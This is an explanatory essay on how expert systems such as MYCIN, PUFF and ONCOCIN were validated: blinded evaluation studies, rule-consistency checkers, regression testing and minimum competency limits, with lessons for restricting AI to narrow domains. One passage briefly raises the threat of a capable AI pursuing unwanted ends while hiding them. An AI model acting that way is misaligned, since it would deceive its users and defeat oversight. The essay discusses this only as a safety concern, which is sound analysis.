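# What expert system validation teaches about restricting AI to narrow domains for safety

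## Expert systems and the idea of keeping AI narrow

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice in one field by applying stored knowledge, usually if-then rules, to a particular case. Researchers began building them in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the mid-1980s had tried them on jobs as different as interpreting lung tests, configuring computers and reading measurements from oil wells. Each program had a small domain, the set of cases and questions its builders had made and tested it to handle.

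Domain restriction means keeping a system to one domain. Some people now propose it as a safety measure for AI far more capable than expert systems, because they think a system with one job can do less damage than one that can do anything. Expert systems are useful for checking that idea because they were narrow from the start and their builders wrote a great deal about their limits.

The best-documented case is MYCIN, a program that advised on bacterial infections, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects about a decade of experiments on MYCIN and its descendants. In his *Foreword* (1984) to that book, the AI pioneer Allen Newell called MYCIN the program that launched the field, though he added that its makers would credit their earlier chemistry program, DENDRAL.

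### How MYCIN worked

A doctor with a very sick patient often has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, which usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more. The MYCIN team had reason to think doctors needed help with this choice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the book's opening chapter, cites a 1972 review of 340 hospital patients receiving antibiotics, in which a panel of experts judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

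MYCIN's two main parts are a knowledge base, which stores rules and facts about infections, and an inference engine, the program that applies them to a patient. The team kept the two separate so that they could add or correct a rule without rewriting the program. The knowledge base held 200 rules in 1975 and later grew to about 450, plus about 1,000 facts in tables, such as the shape and staining of each kind of bacterium.

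In one example rule from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, if the organism is gram-positive (the result of a standard dye test), is spherical, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true) that the expert who supplied the rule chose to show how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. When the conditions are themselves uncertain, the engine multiplies the certainty of the least certain one by the rule's own number. If the doctor is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure about the chains (0.6), the engine records 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in favour of streptococcus, and other rules can raise or lower that figure.

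The engine selects rules by working backward from a goal. Every consultation starts from a single top rule, whose first condition is that the patient has an organism requiring treatment. To test that condition, the engine searches for relevant rules and finds one stating that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment. It then has to establish whether the disease is significant. Five rules bear on this, and one states that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can determine where the sample came from, so the engine prompts the doctor for this information. A full consultation includes 50 or 60 such questions, and the answer to each is used by a rule further up the chain.

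MYCIN gathers evidence for and against a fixed list of 120 organisms and can't propose any others. Rules link only 25 of them directly to evidence, and the engine reaches the rest through tables or the patient's earlier cultures. Most of the program's questions also have a list of acceptable replies. If the doctor's reply doesn't match one, even allowing for synonyms and spelling mistakes, the program displays some sample replies and repeats the question. The doctor also can't volunteer a fact that no question has asked for. The builders called this a "closed world", and it did much to make MYCIN workable. It also means that a doctor who notices something odd about a patient may have no way to enter it.

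### Why the builders chose narrow fields

Early AI researchers hoped to build general problem solvers, programs that would handle many kinds of problem with one powerful method of reasoning, but the results disappointed them. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from a decade of work at Stanford that a program performs well mainly because of the specialist knowledge it contains, and only secondarily because of its method of inference. He wanted programs that were "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". In 1971, he and his colleagues had argued that even human beings, the best general problem solvers known, are weak outside their specialities. They gave the example of a chess master, who is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, later called the general claim the Knowledge Principle,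 which holds that a program needs a great deal of knowledge about the world it operates in to do a complex task well.

Feigenbaum's favourite new example in 1977 was PUFF, a program that interprets lung tests. His group built it by replacing MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs. The job took less than 50 hours of the lung specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. That is decent evidence for his view, since the engine stayed the same and the new expertise came in with the new rules. The evidence is somewhat limited, though, because the MYCIN team found that their engine suited diagnosis, where one weighs a fixed set of data against a list of candidate explanations, but suited planning and continuous monitoring badly. Even the part of MYCIN that put together a drug regimen needed special procedures.

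Expert systems depended on knowledge that people had to put in, and this was slow. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, cites an estimate by the AI researcher Donald Michie that one knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, including the time spent finding and fixing errors. Buchanan concluded that an expert system could cover no more than a narrow slice of a field, so builders learned to choose that slice carefully. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN team's book, the team writes that a suitable problem should, among other things, be narrow enough for people to build the knowledge base in a reasonable time and describable in a small, bounded vocabulary. At GTE Laboratories, Prerau (1985), in *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System*, turned the choice into a formal procedure, with a set of desirable attributes for ranking a company's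 candidate projects.

These are reasons of performance and cost, since a narrow program could be made to work with the people and computers available. The idea of narrowness as a safeguard came later, in proposals such as those for "tool AI" (roughly, AI that informs or assists people and does not pursue goals on its own). The builders of MYCIN were not trying to contain anything, so where the system's limits held, it was often because extending it was hard.

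### Four kinds of restriction

"Narrow" can mean several things, and a system can be narrow in one way while being broad in another.

Builders can restrict an expert system's knowledge, but such limits typically last only until somebody writes more rules. MYCIN at first contained nothing about viruses or disease-causing fungi. When the team extended it to meningitis, which either can cause, they added knowledge of both without having to redesign the inference engine.

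A restriction on task, by contrast, limits what a system does with its knowledge. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation developed with Carnegie-Mellon University and later named XCON, only configured orders for VAX computers. It took a customer's order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe R1 in *Expert Systems* and also give an example that shows the difference between knowledge and task. A payroll program contains a fair amount of tax law, but it can't calculate how much an employee would save with two more deductions, because its programmers built it to use that knowledge in only one way. The distinction matters for today's general-purpose models, which their developers train on broad data to do many tasks. A company that lets such a model answer only questions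 about its own products has restricted the model's task without reducing its knowledge.

An expert system's authority to act can also be restricted. MYCIN recommended drugs, and a doctor decided whether to prescribe them. Newell thought the name "expert system" was a pun, because the program is expert in some human skill and also plays the part of an expert called in for advice. Leaving the decision to a doctor protects patients only to the extent that the doctor can judge the advice. To help with this, the MYCIN team let doctors type WHY at any question to see the rule that had prompted it. When the team surveyed physicians, it found that they would accept a system only if it gave explanations of this kind, partly because the doctor would be legally responsible.

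Finally, developers can restrict where a system is used. Feigenbaum's group built PUFF with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, for the centre's own lung-testing laboratory. It worked from the laboratory's instrument readings and a few items from the patient's record, and its rules came from a specialist on the staff. People in that laboratory could have a good idea of which machine had produced the readings and what sort of patients were tested there. The setting matters because some expertise is local. The MYCIN team mention that 82% of the *E. coli* bacteria isolated at Stanford Hospital were sensitive to the antibiotic gentamicin in laboratory tests. The figure could be quite different at another hospital, and advice that was sound at Stanford might be poor there even for a patient with the same symptoms.

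### Two dangers

An expert system can do harm because it doesn't know enough. Faced with a case its builders didn't foresee, it can apply the rules it has and recommend the wrong drug. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, called this kind of failure "brittleness" and counted it among the major limitations of large software. It is dangerous as well as inconvenient because the program may give no sign of trouble. In 1981 Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the characteristics of expert systems, and Bobrow and colleagues made much the same complaint five years later. MYCIN did warn the user when too many facts about a patient were missing, but that check would not catch an unfamiliar disease if the doctor had answered every question.

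Restricting a system's knowledge does nothing by itself to remove this danger, and can make it worse, because a smaller knowledge base covers fewer situations. Protection has to come from keeping unsuitable cases away from the system, or from a person who can overrule it.

It also has to come from testing, which engineers divide into verification and validation. Verification checks that a system is built as specified, for example that its rules don't contradict one another. Validation checks that it performs well enough at its real task. For verification, the MYCIN team had programs that compared new rules with old ones and found gaps in chains of reasoning. These helped with debugging, but the team concluded that such analysis wasn't enough and that the best test of a knowledge base was to run it on cases. If someone had typed "clumps" instead of "chains" in the streptococcus rule, for example,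 the rule could still have been well formed but would have pointed to the wrong bacterium. PUFF's builders extracted their rules from 100 cases and validated them on 150 others, where the program's diagnoses agreed with the expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. MYCIN went through three evaluations, and in the last, outside specialists disagreed with its advice no more often than with that of Stanford's own experts.

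Even in a closed world, testing can cover only a sample of possible cases. If MYCIN recommends treatment against the six most likely organisms out of 120, there are over three billion possible sets of six. Most of these make no medical sense, as the team pointed out, but the rest were still too many to check one at a time.

The other danger is that a capable system understands the situation well enough but uses that understanding to do something its users don't want, perhaps while hiding it. Much of the current concern about advanced AI is about this danger.

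Expert systems give direct evidence only on the danger of ignorance. MYCIN never schemed against a doctor, but its narrow domain doesn't explain that. It matched conditions that people had written against answers that people had typed in, and a version with ten times as many rules, covering all of medicine, would have been just as harmless in this respect. We could credit the restriction only if a broader version had misbehaved, and there was no such version. On this second danger, the old record offers only indirect evidence on whether limits of each kind stay in place once people have reasons to loosen them, which matters because a limit that erodes protects against neither danger.

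The record of expert systems bears on whether keeping a system narrow makes it safe, and on whether the system stays narrow. The second question is at least as hard as the first. The number of rules in MYCIN more than doubled in a few years. By 1987 Feigenbaum, a leading advocate of specialised knowledge, was arguing that it would not be enough. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and Lenat proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with distant fields. If they were right, the obvious way to correct a narrow system's mistakes is to broaden it.

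## How MYCIN was tested within its domain

The MYCIN team ran three formal tests of the program's advice in the 1970s, designing each new test to fix faults in the previous one. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the team's book, gives the history. By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, correcting the rules whenever a case exposed a problem. The project's physicians were increasingly impressed. But critics had faulted the evidence for many medical programs because it rested on favourable anecdotes, so Shortliffe designed an experiment and reported it in his 1974 dissertation.

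### Two studies of blood infections

In the 1974 study, five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through MYCIN to see how it worked, then read printouts of the program's questions and advice for the other 14. The MYCIN team asked for their opinions on each step: whether the patient needed treatment, whether the organisms found were significant, what they were, and which drugs to give. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%.

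MYCIN's score seemed too low for an expert program, but nobody knew what a human expert would have scored. The judges knew they were assessing a computer, and there was evidence that they held it to different, perhaps stricter, standards than a human consultant. They complained that a transcript of questions and answers gave them no real feel for the patient. All five worked at Stanford, in the hospital where the team had built MYCIN. Critics pointed out that prescribing habits and drug resistance vary by region, so the panel's ratings revealed little about how experts elsewhere would judge the advice.

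The next study began in January 1976. The team recruited ten judges, five from Stanford and five from other centres, and paid them a small fee. Project staff selected 15 consecutive patients with positive blood samples, excluding certain groups such as outpatients. Each judge read a clinical summary and wrote down a diagnosis and a treatment before seeing MYCIN's recommendation, so that the team could compare each expert's independent answer with the program's. Stanley Cohen, the project's principal investigator, gave preliminary results in a grant application of about 1977, when nine of the ten judges had replied.

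The approval rating was again about 75%, although the team had improved the rules considerably since 1974. In Cohen's figures, this is a share of individual ratings. MYCIN recommended treatment for 11 of the 15 patients, so the nine judges gave 99 ratings of its drug choices, about three-quarters of them favourable. Counting by patient gives a much higher number, since a majority of the judges accepted the treatment in 10 of the 11 cases, or 90.9%. That method leaves out the judges who disagreed with the majority. If seven of the nine judges approved each treatment, the program would score 78% by ratings and 100% by patients.

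The 1979 paper on this study also reports that MYCIN scored 90.9% by the standards of the Stanford experts. This is presumably the same kind of count, with MYCIN passing on ten of eleven patients. The Stanford judges shared the local habits that had shaped MYCIN's rules, so their standard was probably easier to meet.

Cohen also reported that MYCIN's treatment was identical to the judge's own in only 12% of ratings, while any two judges chose identical treatments 35% of the time. The judges still found most of MYCIN's choices acceptable. Cohen warned that the comparison was incomplete because the judges had not rated each other's choices, so the team couldn't tell whether 75% was a poor score or about the best anyone could get.

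The judges rated some parts of the program higher than others. They disagreed with MYCIN in only 3 of 36 ratings of patients whose samples it had classified as contaminated. They rated its overall performance good or excellent 59% of the time and poor 13%. One of the nine judges saw considerable value in MYCIN as a clinical tool at the time, and two saw none.

### The meningitis study

The third study covered meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) describe a design that blinded the judges, so they didn't know whose advice they were reading. One judge in the 1976 study had objected that a computer couldn't adequately judge how sick a patient was. Blinding removes that kind of objection, fair or not, and lets human doctors take the same test.

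A physician who knew neither MYCIN's methods nor its meningitis rules chose ten patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The physician looked for difficult, diverse cases, with at most three viral and at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial origin. The team ran the unmodified program on a detailed summary of each patient's condition before treatment. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same summaries. None of them had worked on MYCIN, and they could use any textbook and take as long as they liked. The treatments the county hospital had actually given made up the tenth set of prescriptions.

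Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges didn't know that a computer program had written some of them. For each patient, each judge gave their own recommendation and then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two categories as approval.

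| Prescriber | Approving ratings (of 80) | Patients for whom most judges approved (of 10) | Patients whose treatable infection the drugs missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
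| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, with only two more approvals out of 80 than the best faculty member. An analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between groups, found a significant difference in how the judges rated the ten prescribers (p < 0.01). That isn't surprising, since the student scored 30%, and it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. Yu and colleagues conclude only that the program compared favourably with Stanford's specialists.

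The blinded judges approved of 65% of MYCIN's advice, compared with about 75% for the earlier panels. The disease was different and the cases were deliberately hard, so the drop is not evidence either way on whether the earlier judges had been prejudiced. The new design added human scores for comparison.

The team had originally felt that a majority of experts should approve of MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. After no prescriber in the meningitis study scored above 70%, the team decided that 90% had probably been unrealistic. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives 70–80% as the best rating that faculty members received, but in the published figures none of the five faculty members won approval in more than 62.5% of ratings or for more than half of the patients.

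Lowering the mark makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a program is as good as a consultant, but it is less reassuring as a safety rule. The 90% mark limited how often the program could give advice that most experts would reject. Requiring the program to be as good as the faculty sets no such limit, because that standard depends on how good the faculty are.

In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges, it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, four judges prescribed penicillin as MYCIN did, while the other four added chloramphenicol and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Most judges wanted ampicillin and gentamicin for an infection with group B streptococcus, and most used a combination for one with *Listeria*. The disagreement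 was over how much to guard against other organisms before the laboratory result came back. Penicillin would have worked against the actual organism in all three patients.

### Why experts set the standard

The gold standard in an evaluation is the answer taken as correct, such as a biopsy result for a new blood test or an autopsy finding for a diagnosis. The MYCIN team considered using the organism the laboratory eventually found or what happened to the patient, but rejected both as the main standard.

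The MYCIN team counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why with an example. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs that cover four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a fifth, a rare one that even the experts on the case hadn't expected. Calling the advice a mistake seems wrong, given what anyone knew at the time. The patient's outcome is no better as a guide, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug.

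This is a fair way to judge a decision made under uncertainty, but it can't detect errors that the program shares with its judges. MYCIN was especially likely to share their errors because its rules came from specialists in the same field. Nobody had tested the judges in the same way. The chapter acknowledges that people usually recognise experts by their training, experience and publications, and much less often by measuring how good their decisions are.

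Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. They didn't rely on that check alone, because a doctor can pass it by prescribing many drugs. The county hospital's doctors never failed this check, but they gave two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients, and six of those eight needed only one drug or none. Extra drugs expose patients to toxic effects and further infections.

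The prescribers ranked differently on the two measures. Faculty 1 had the second-highest approval rating and missed a treatable infection, while Faculty 5 had the second-lowest and missed none. In one case where MYCIN chose drugs for tuberculosis, two of the eight judges marked them as unacceptable. Untreated bacterial or tuberculous meningitis is often fatal, so a safety test should give the most weight to missed infections, and expert approval was a poor proxy for them.

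### How much the judges disagreed

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that in 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 ratings to check their reliability. He first looked for judges who contradicted themselves, either by rejecting a treatment identical to their own or by giving different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. He found 37 inconsistent ratings, or 4.6%. Many probably came from judges who had looked at the doses despite instructions to ignore them.

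Disagreement between judges was a much bigger problem. Letsinger counted how often each possible pair of judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable. The average was 59.1%. Across the study, the judges approved 53.5% of prescriptions, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about half the time (0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50). The specialists therefore agreed only about nine percentage points more often than chance.

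He also counted how many of the 100 prescriptions had a clear verdict. He called a prescription generally acceptable if at least six of the eight judges approved it, and generally unacceptable if no more than two did. Fifty-three of the 100 received three to five approvals, which left no two-thirds majority either way.

Letsinger then looked for a cause of the disagreement that he could correct for. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across patients and prescribers, so a few unusual ones had not produced most of it. Differences in the judges' leniency did not appear to explain it either, since pairs with similar approval rates agreed no more than pairs with different ones (a rank correlation of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero). He found slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much. Specialists in this field seem to have really differed about what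 to prescribe for hard cases. Yu and colleagues expected that more routine patients would have produced more agreement.

When judges disagree a great deal, every prescriber's score moves toward the middle, and real differences in skill become hard to see. A program will then tend to look no worse than the experts even if it is somewhat worse. The meningitis study still detected some differences, since the student and the resident scored well below most of the faculty. But it could easily have missed a moderate gap between MYCIN and a good specialist.

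There is some sign of such a gap. When a judge's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, Letsinger could score that judge using the other seven judges' ratings. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than all ten prescribers, including MYCIN. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges could look ahead at all ten prescriptions before settling on their own. Still, the claim that MYCIN performed at the level of experts is best supported for the experts at Stanford.

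### What ten patients can show

The most relevant result for safety is that MYCIN missed no treatable infections in ten patients. To see how much this supports, suppose MYCIN has a true miss rate *p*, the share of all such patients whose treatable infection its drugs would fail to cover. If the ten patients are like independent draws from that population, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

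To find the largest *p* that is plausible given a clean result, we follow the usual convention of ruling out values that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26. So, at 95% confidence, ten clean cases are compatible with a program that misses a treatable infection in about one patient in four.

The same formula shows how little the result separates MYCIN from its competitors. The five faculty members missed 2 infections in 50 prescriptions, or 4%. A program with that miss rate would have about a 66% chance of getting through ten patients without a miss (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). At the resident's 10% miss rate, the chance would be about 35%. Only a rate like the student's 30% is hard to reconcile with MYCIN's clean record, since the chance would then be under 3%.

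Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes far more cases. It requires 299 cases without a miss, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. A single miss would raise the requirement to 473 cases. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 cases without a miss. In general, *n* cases without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
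| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation of their study and explain that they had to consider the judges' time. This was a real concern, since some specialists in the 1976 study had taken more than a year to return their booklets on 15 patients. But missed infections can be counted from the laboratory's eventual findings, without a panel. At 50 or 60 questions a consultation, testing MYCIN on 299 patients would have meant typing in about 15,000 to 18,000 answers, which is tedious but possible. Finding that many patients with meningitis and complete records would probably have been harder.

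The team had tried the program on several hundred other meningitis cases, and Yu and colleagues write that these confirmed its competence, but they don't say how many it missed. The team also revised the rules when a case went badly, and a case used to correct a program can't then serve as an independent test of it. The 299 cases would have to be new, and the program would have to stay unchanged throughout the test.

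Even the 26% depends on treating the ten patients as a random sample, which they were not. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes them as randomly selected, but according to the study, the physician picked them for difficulty and variety. Yu and colleagues defend this choice by saying that consecutive patients might have been too similar. That is a good reason for testing the program's limits, but the results don't estimate how often MYCIN would fail in ordinary use. The average patient there would be easier, but some would have conditions that none of the ten had.

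The results depended heavily on the choice of patients. Five of the seven missed infections in the study involved one patient with tuberculous meningitis, for whom half of the ten prescribers chose ineffective drugs or none. The patient had had headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, a subtle clue to tuberculosis that MYCIN's rules took into account. If the study had used a more obvious case instead, nearly all the prescribers might have missed no infections.

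### What the tests left out

All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study couldn't show what MYCIN would do with a patient who had a different disease. Someone else had already worked out which program or specialist each patient needed.

Somebody had also summarized each patient's case in writing, and MYCIN received only what was in the summary. The test therefore didn't show how it would perform if a hurried doctor overlooked a rash or misunderstood a question. Yu and colleagues say that the physician who chose the patients didn't know MYCIN's rules, but they don't say whether the same was true of whoever wrote the summaries. A writer who knew which facts the program prompted users for could have helped it unintentionally. The human prescribers worked from the same summaries, so the comparison with them was fair, but they too had no patient to examine.

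Doctors had already treated all ten patients in the meningitis study before it began, so none received treatment on MYCIN's advice. The tests therefore measured the quality of MYCIN's recommendations, but did not show whether doctors would follow them or catch the bad ones, or whether patients would do better. The team had planned from the start to try MYCIN on the hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, that experiment never took place.

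The team knew how much remained to be done. *The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine stages:

1. Designing the system and stating its long-range goals, including how to measure success.
2. Building a prototype that shows the idea is feasible.
3. Running informal test cases and correcting what goes wrong.
4. Formally testing the quality of its decisions.
5. Formally testing whether the intended users find it acceptable.
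6. Running it for an extended period in one trial setting.
7. Studying its usefulness on a large scale, with a different community of users.
8. Changing the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Releasing it, with firm plans to maintain it and keep it up to date.

Many systems never got past stage 3. Only a few reached stage 4, and the chapter's main examples are MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, SRI International's mineral exploration program. Essentially no expert system had been formally assessed at stage 5. The problems of having many users outside the developers' control arise in stages 6 and 7, so in the early 1980s there was hardly any formal evidence about them.

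A system's decisions are tested before its acceptance by doctors, so if doctors refuse to use a system whose decisions have proved good, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the typing or the explanations. But a system can later fail a stage it has passed. When a formal test reveals a weakness, the builders return to stage 3 and add rules, which, the chapter warns, can interact with old ones and cause errors in cases the program used to get right. The chapter recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after every change.

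MYCIN's decisions on the meningitis cases barely changed when Clancey and Cooper varied the certainty factors over a wide range, which suggested that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers attached to them. In a field like infectious disease, that content needs frequent revision. Yu and colleagues credited part of MYCIN's success to recent additions, including a treatment so new that only the latest specialist journals described it. MYCIN would gradually have lost that advantage if its rules had not been updated after the test.

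## Checking the rules and limiting the worst failures

After any change to a knowledge base, earlier test results may no longer hold, and no team could ask eight specialists to mark a hundred prescriptions each time it added a rule. Builders therefore also inspected the rules directly. Because an expert system stores its rules separately from the engine that applies them, another program can check the rules for mistakes before anyone runs a case.

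### Finding gaps and contradictions

In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program for checking ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that people in the field generally believe the checking program was the first of its kind.

Each ONCOCIN rule sets one quantity, such as a drug's dose, in a stated context, such as a particular combination of drugs. The checker groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context. For each group, it finds the conditions its rules mention, lists every combination of their values, and works out which rules apply to each combination. Two rules that apply to the same combination conflict if they give different results and are redundant if they give the same result. If no rule applies to a combination,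 one may be missing.

For example, suppose four rules set the dose of a drug using three conditions, each with three possible values: the patient's white blood cell count (normal, low or very low), kidney function (normal, reduced or poor), and reaction to the last dose (none, mild or severe). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

- Rule A: if the count and the kidneys are both normal, give the full dose.
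- Rule B: if the reaction was severe, give nothing.
- Rule C: if the count is very low, give half the dose.
- Rule D: if the count is very low and the kidneys are poor, give half the dose.

| Blood count | Kidneys | No reaction | Mild reaction | Severe reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | A | A | A and B conflict |
| Normal | Reduced | no rule | no rule | B |
| Normal | Poor | no rule | no rule | B |
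| Low | Normal | no rule | no rule | B |
| Low | Reduced | no rule | no rule | B |
| Low | Poor | no rule | no rule | B |
| Very low | Normal | C | C | B and C conflict |
| Very low | Reduced | C | C | B and C conflict |
| Very low | Poor | C and D redundant | C and D redundant | B conflicts with C and D |

Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but together they leave ten combinations without an answer. All four conflicts involve a severe reaction, where giving the drug could do serious harm, so the rules' author probably meant Rule B to override the others. Rule D is redundant because Rule C already covers every patient Rule D applies to.

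Suwa and colleagues demonstrate their checker on ONCOCIN's rules for the drug Cytoxan, after a builder had added one rule and deleted another. Of only eight combinations of conditions, one had two redundant rules, another had two rules that gave different doses, and two had no rule. Both gaps concerned patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose.

An expert still has to review the results, because some of what the checker flags is harmless. It might report that a rule about pregnant men is missing. But it also suggested rules that ONCOCIN's cancer specialist had overlooked. In a system like MYCIN, which adds up evidence, even redundant rules can cause errors, because the engine counts the same evidence twice.

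The check can find gaps only among the variables and values that the rules already mention. Suppose the invented drug is dangerous for people who take a certain heart medicine. None of the four rules mentions other medicines, so the table has no column for them. If the author filled all ten gaps and settled all four conflicts, the rules would pass the check but still harm those patients. Values can be missing too. The Cytoxan rules mentioned only the first treatment cycle by number, so the checker grouped all the others as "other". If the sixth cycle needed a special dose, the table would not show it. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) points out that completeness checks can't establish that a system's knowledge is complete. They therefore offer little protection against out-of-domain cases, which often differ from ordinary ones in ways that nobody thought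 to write a rule about.

Early checkers also compared rules only in pairs, so they missed contradictions that arise through a chain of rules. Rushby's 1988 report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, gives an example. Suppose that P or Q implies A, Q or R implies B, A implies D, and B implies not-D. No two of these rules have the same conditions and opposite results, but if Q is true, the engine will conclude both D and not-D. Later tools could trace such chains.

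There is only a little evidence on how well checkers worked. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* reviews five studies, including one in which researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A simple pairwise checker found 19% to 38% of the faults, depending on the stage of development they came from. Tests on cases found 54% to 92%, but the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which most are not. In another study, researchers tried a more thorough checker on four real systems and found genuine and potentially serious faults in all of them. Checking rules seems to have been worth doing, but not as a substitute for running cases.

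### Rerunning old cases

A new rule can pass these checks and still make previously correct answers wrong. ONCOCIN's engine stops once a rule has set the dose, and it tries default rules last. If a new rule's conditions are slightly too broad, the rule will replace the default answer for every patient who meets them, including those for whom the default was correct. In MYCIN, a rule that adds weight to one organism can rank it above another in cases the rule's author never considered.

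The usual safeguard is regression testing, which means rerunning a library of old cases, as the MYCIN team recommended. EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN's engine for building other expert systems, included a tool that compared the new results with stored correct answers and generated explanations of why the system had reached a wrong conclusion or failed to reach the right one.

A library of test cases can catch errors only on the cases it contains. If the team collects cases mainly from past problems, few of them will resemble future ones. When medical practice changes, someone has to revise the stored answers as well as the rules.

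Some builders instead arranged the rules so that correcting one would not change how the others handled their cases. In a scheme called ripple-down rules, each case falls under exactly one rule, and the builder corrects an error by attaching an exception to that rule. The exception can affect only cases that the rule used to handle, so few old cases need rechecking. When researchers rebuilt a thyroid diagnosis system of about 650 rules in this way, they could develop ten rules an hour, up from about two a day.

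### How badly a system may perform

In a workshop paper of the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby (1988) argued that for many systems the important question about deployment is "how badly can it fail?" The existing tests were not designed to answer that. MYCIN's meningitis study had 10 cases, and the acceptance tests of R1, the program that configured computer orders, had 50. In his NASA report, Rushby observed that trials this small seemed meant to show that a system could perform like an expert, not to find out how often it performed badly.

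NASA was interested in expert systems that could help airline pilots diagnose faults and manage fuel. Engineers test ordinary software against written requirements, but expert systems rarely had any, partly because nobody could say exactly what an expert would do. Rushby proposed separating the requirements people could state precisely from those they couldn't.

Service requirements cover everything other than expertise, such as the format of the inputs, the speed of the program and the explanations it must provide. Developers can write and test these as rigorously as for any other program. Competency requirements cover the system's knowledge and skill, and come in two kinds. A desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with a human expert, and may have to stay vague. A minimum competency requirement sets a limit on how badly the system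 may perform. Rushby wanted this limit to be precise, and thought people's acceptance of AI in critical uses might depend on meeting it.

His main example is AALPS, the Automated Air Load Planning System, which SRI International developed to plan how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Defining the best plan would be hard, and telling whether a given plan was the best would be harder still. But when a crew drops equipment by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced as heavy loads move through it and out. A separate program can compute the centre of gravity at each stage of unloading and reject any plan that takes it outside the limits.

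Suppose a plan puts a 10-tonne vehicle 4 metres ahead of the aircraft's balance point, another 10-tonne vehicle 2 metres behind it, and a 5-tonne vehicle 4 metres behind it. If we ignore the aircraft's own weight and count distances toward the tail as positive, the cargo's centre of gravity is (−40 + 20 + 20) / 25 = 0, so the cargo is balanced. To drop the small vehicle, the crew first moves it to a ramp 10 metres behind the balance point. The centre of gravity is then (−40 + 20 + 50) / 25 = 1.2 metres toward the tail. If the limit is 1 metre, the checker rejects the plan, even though the cargo was balanced at take-off.

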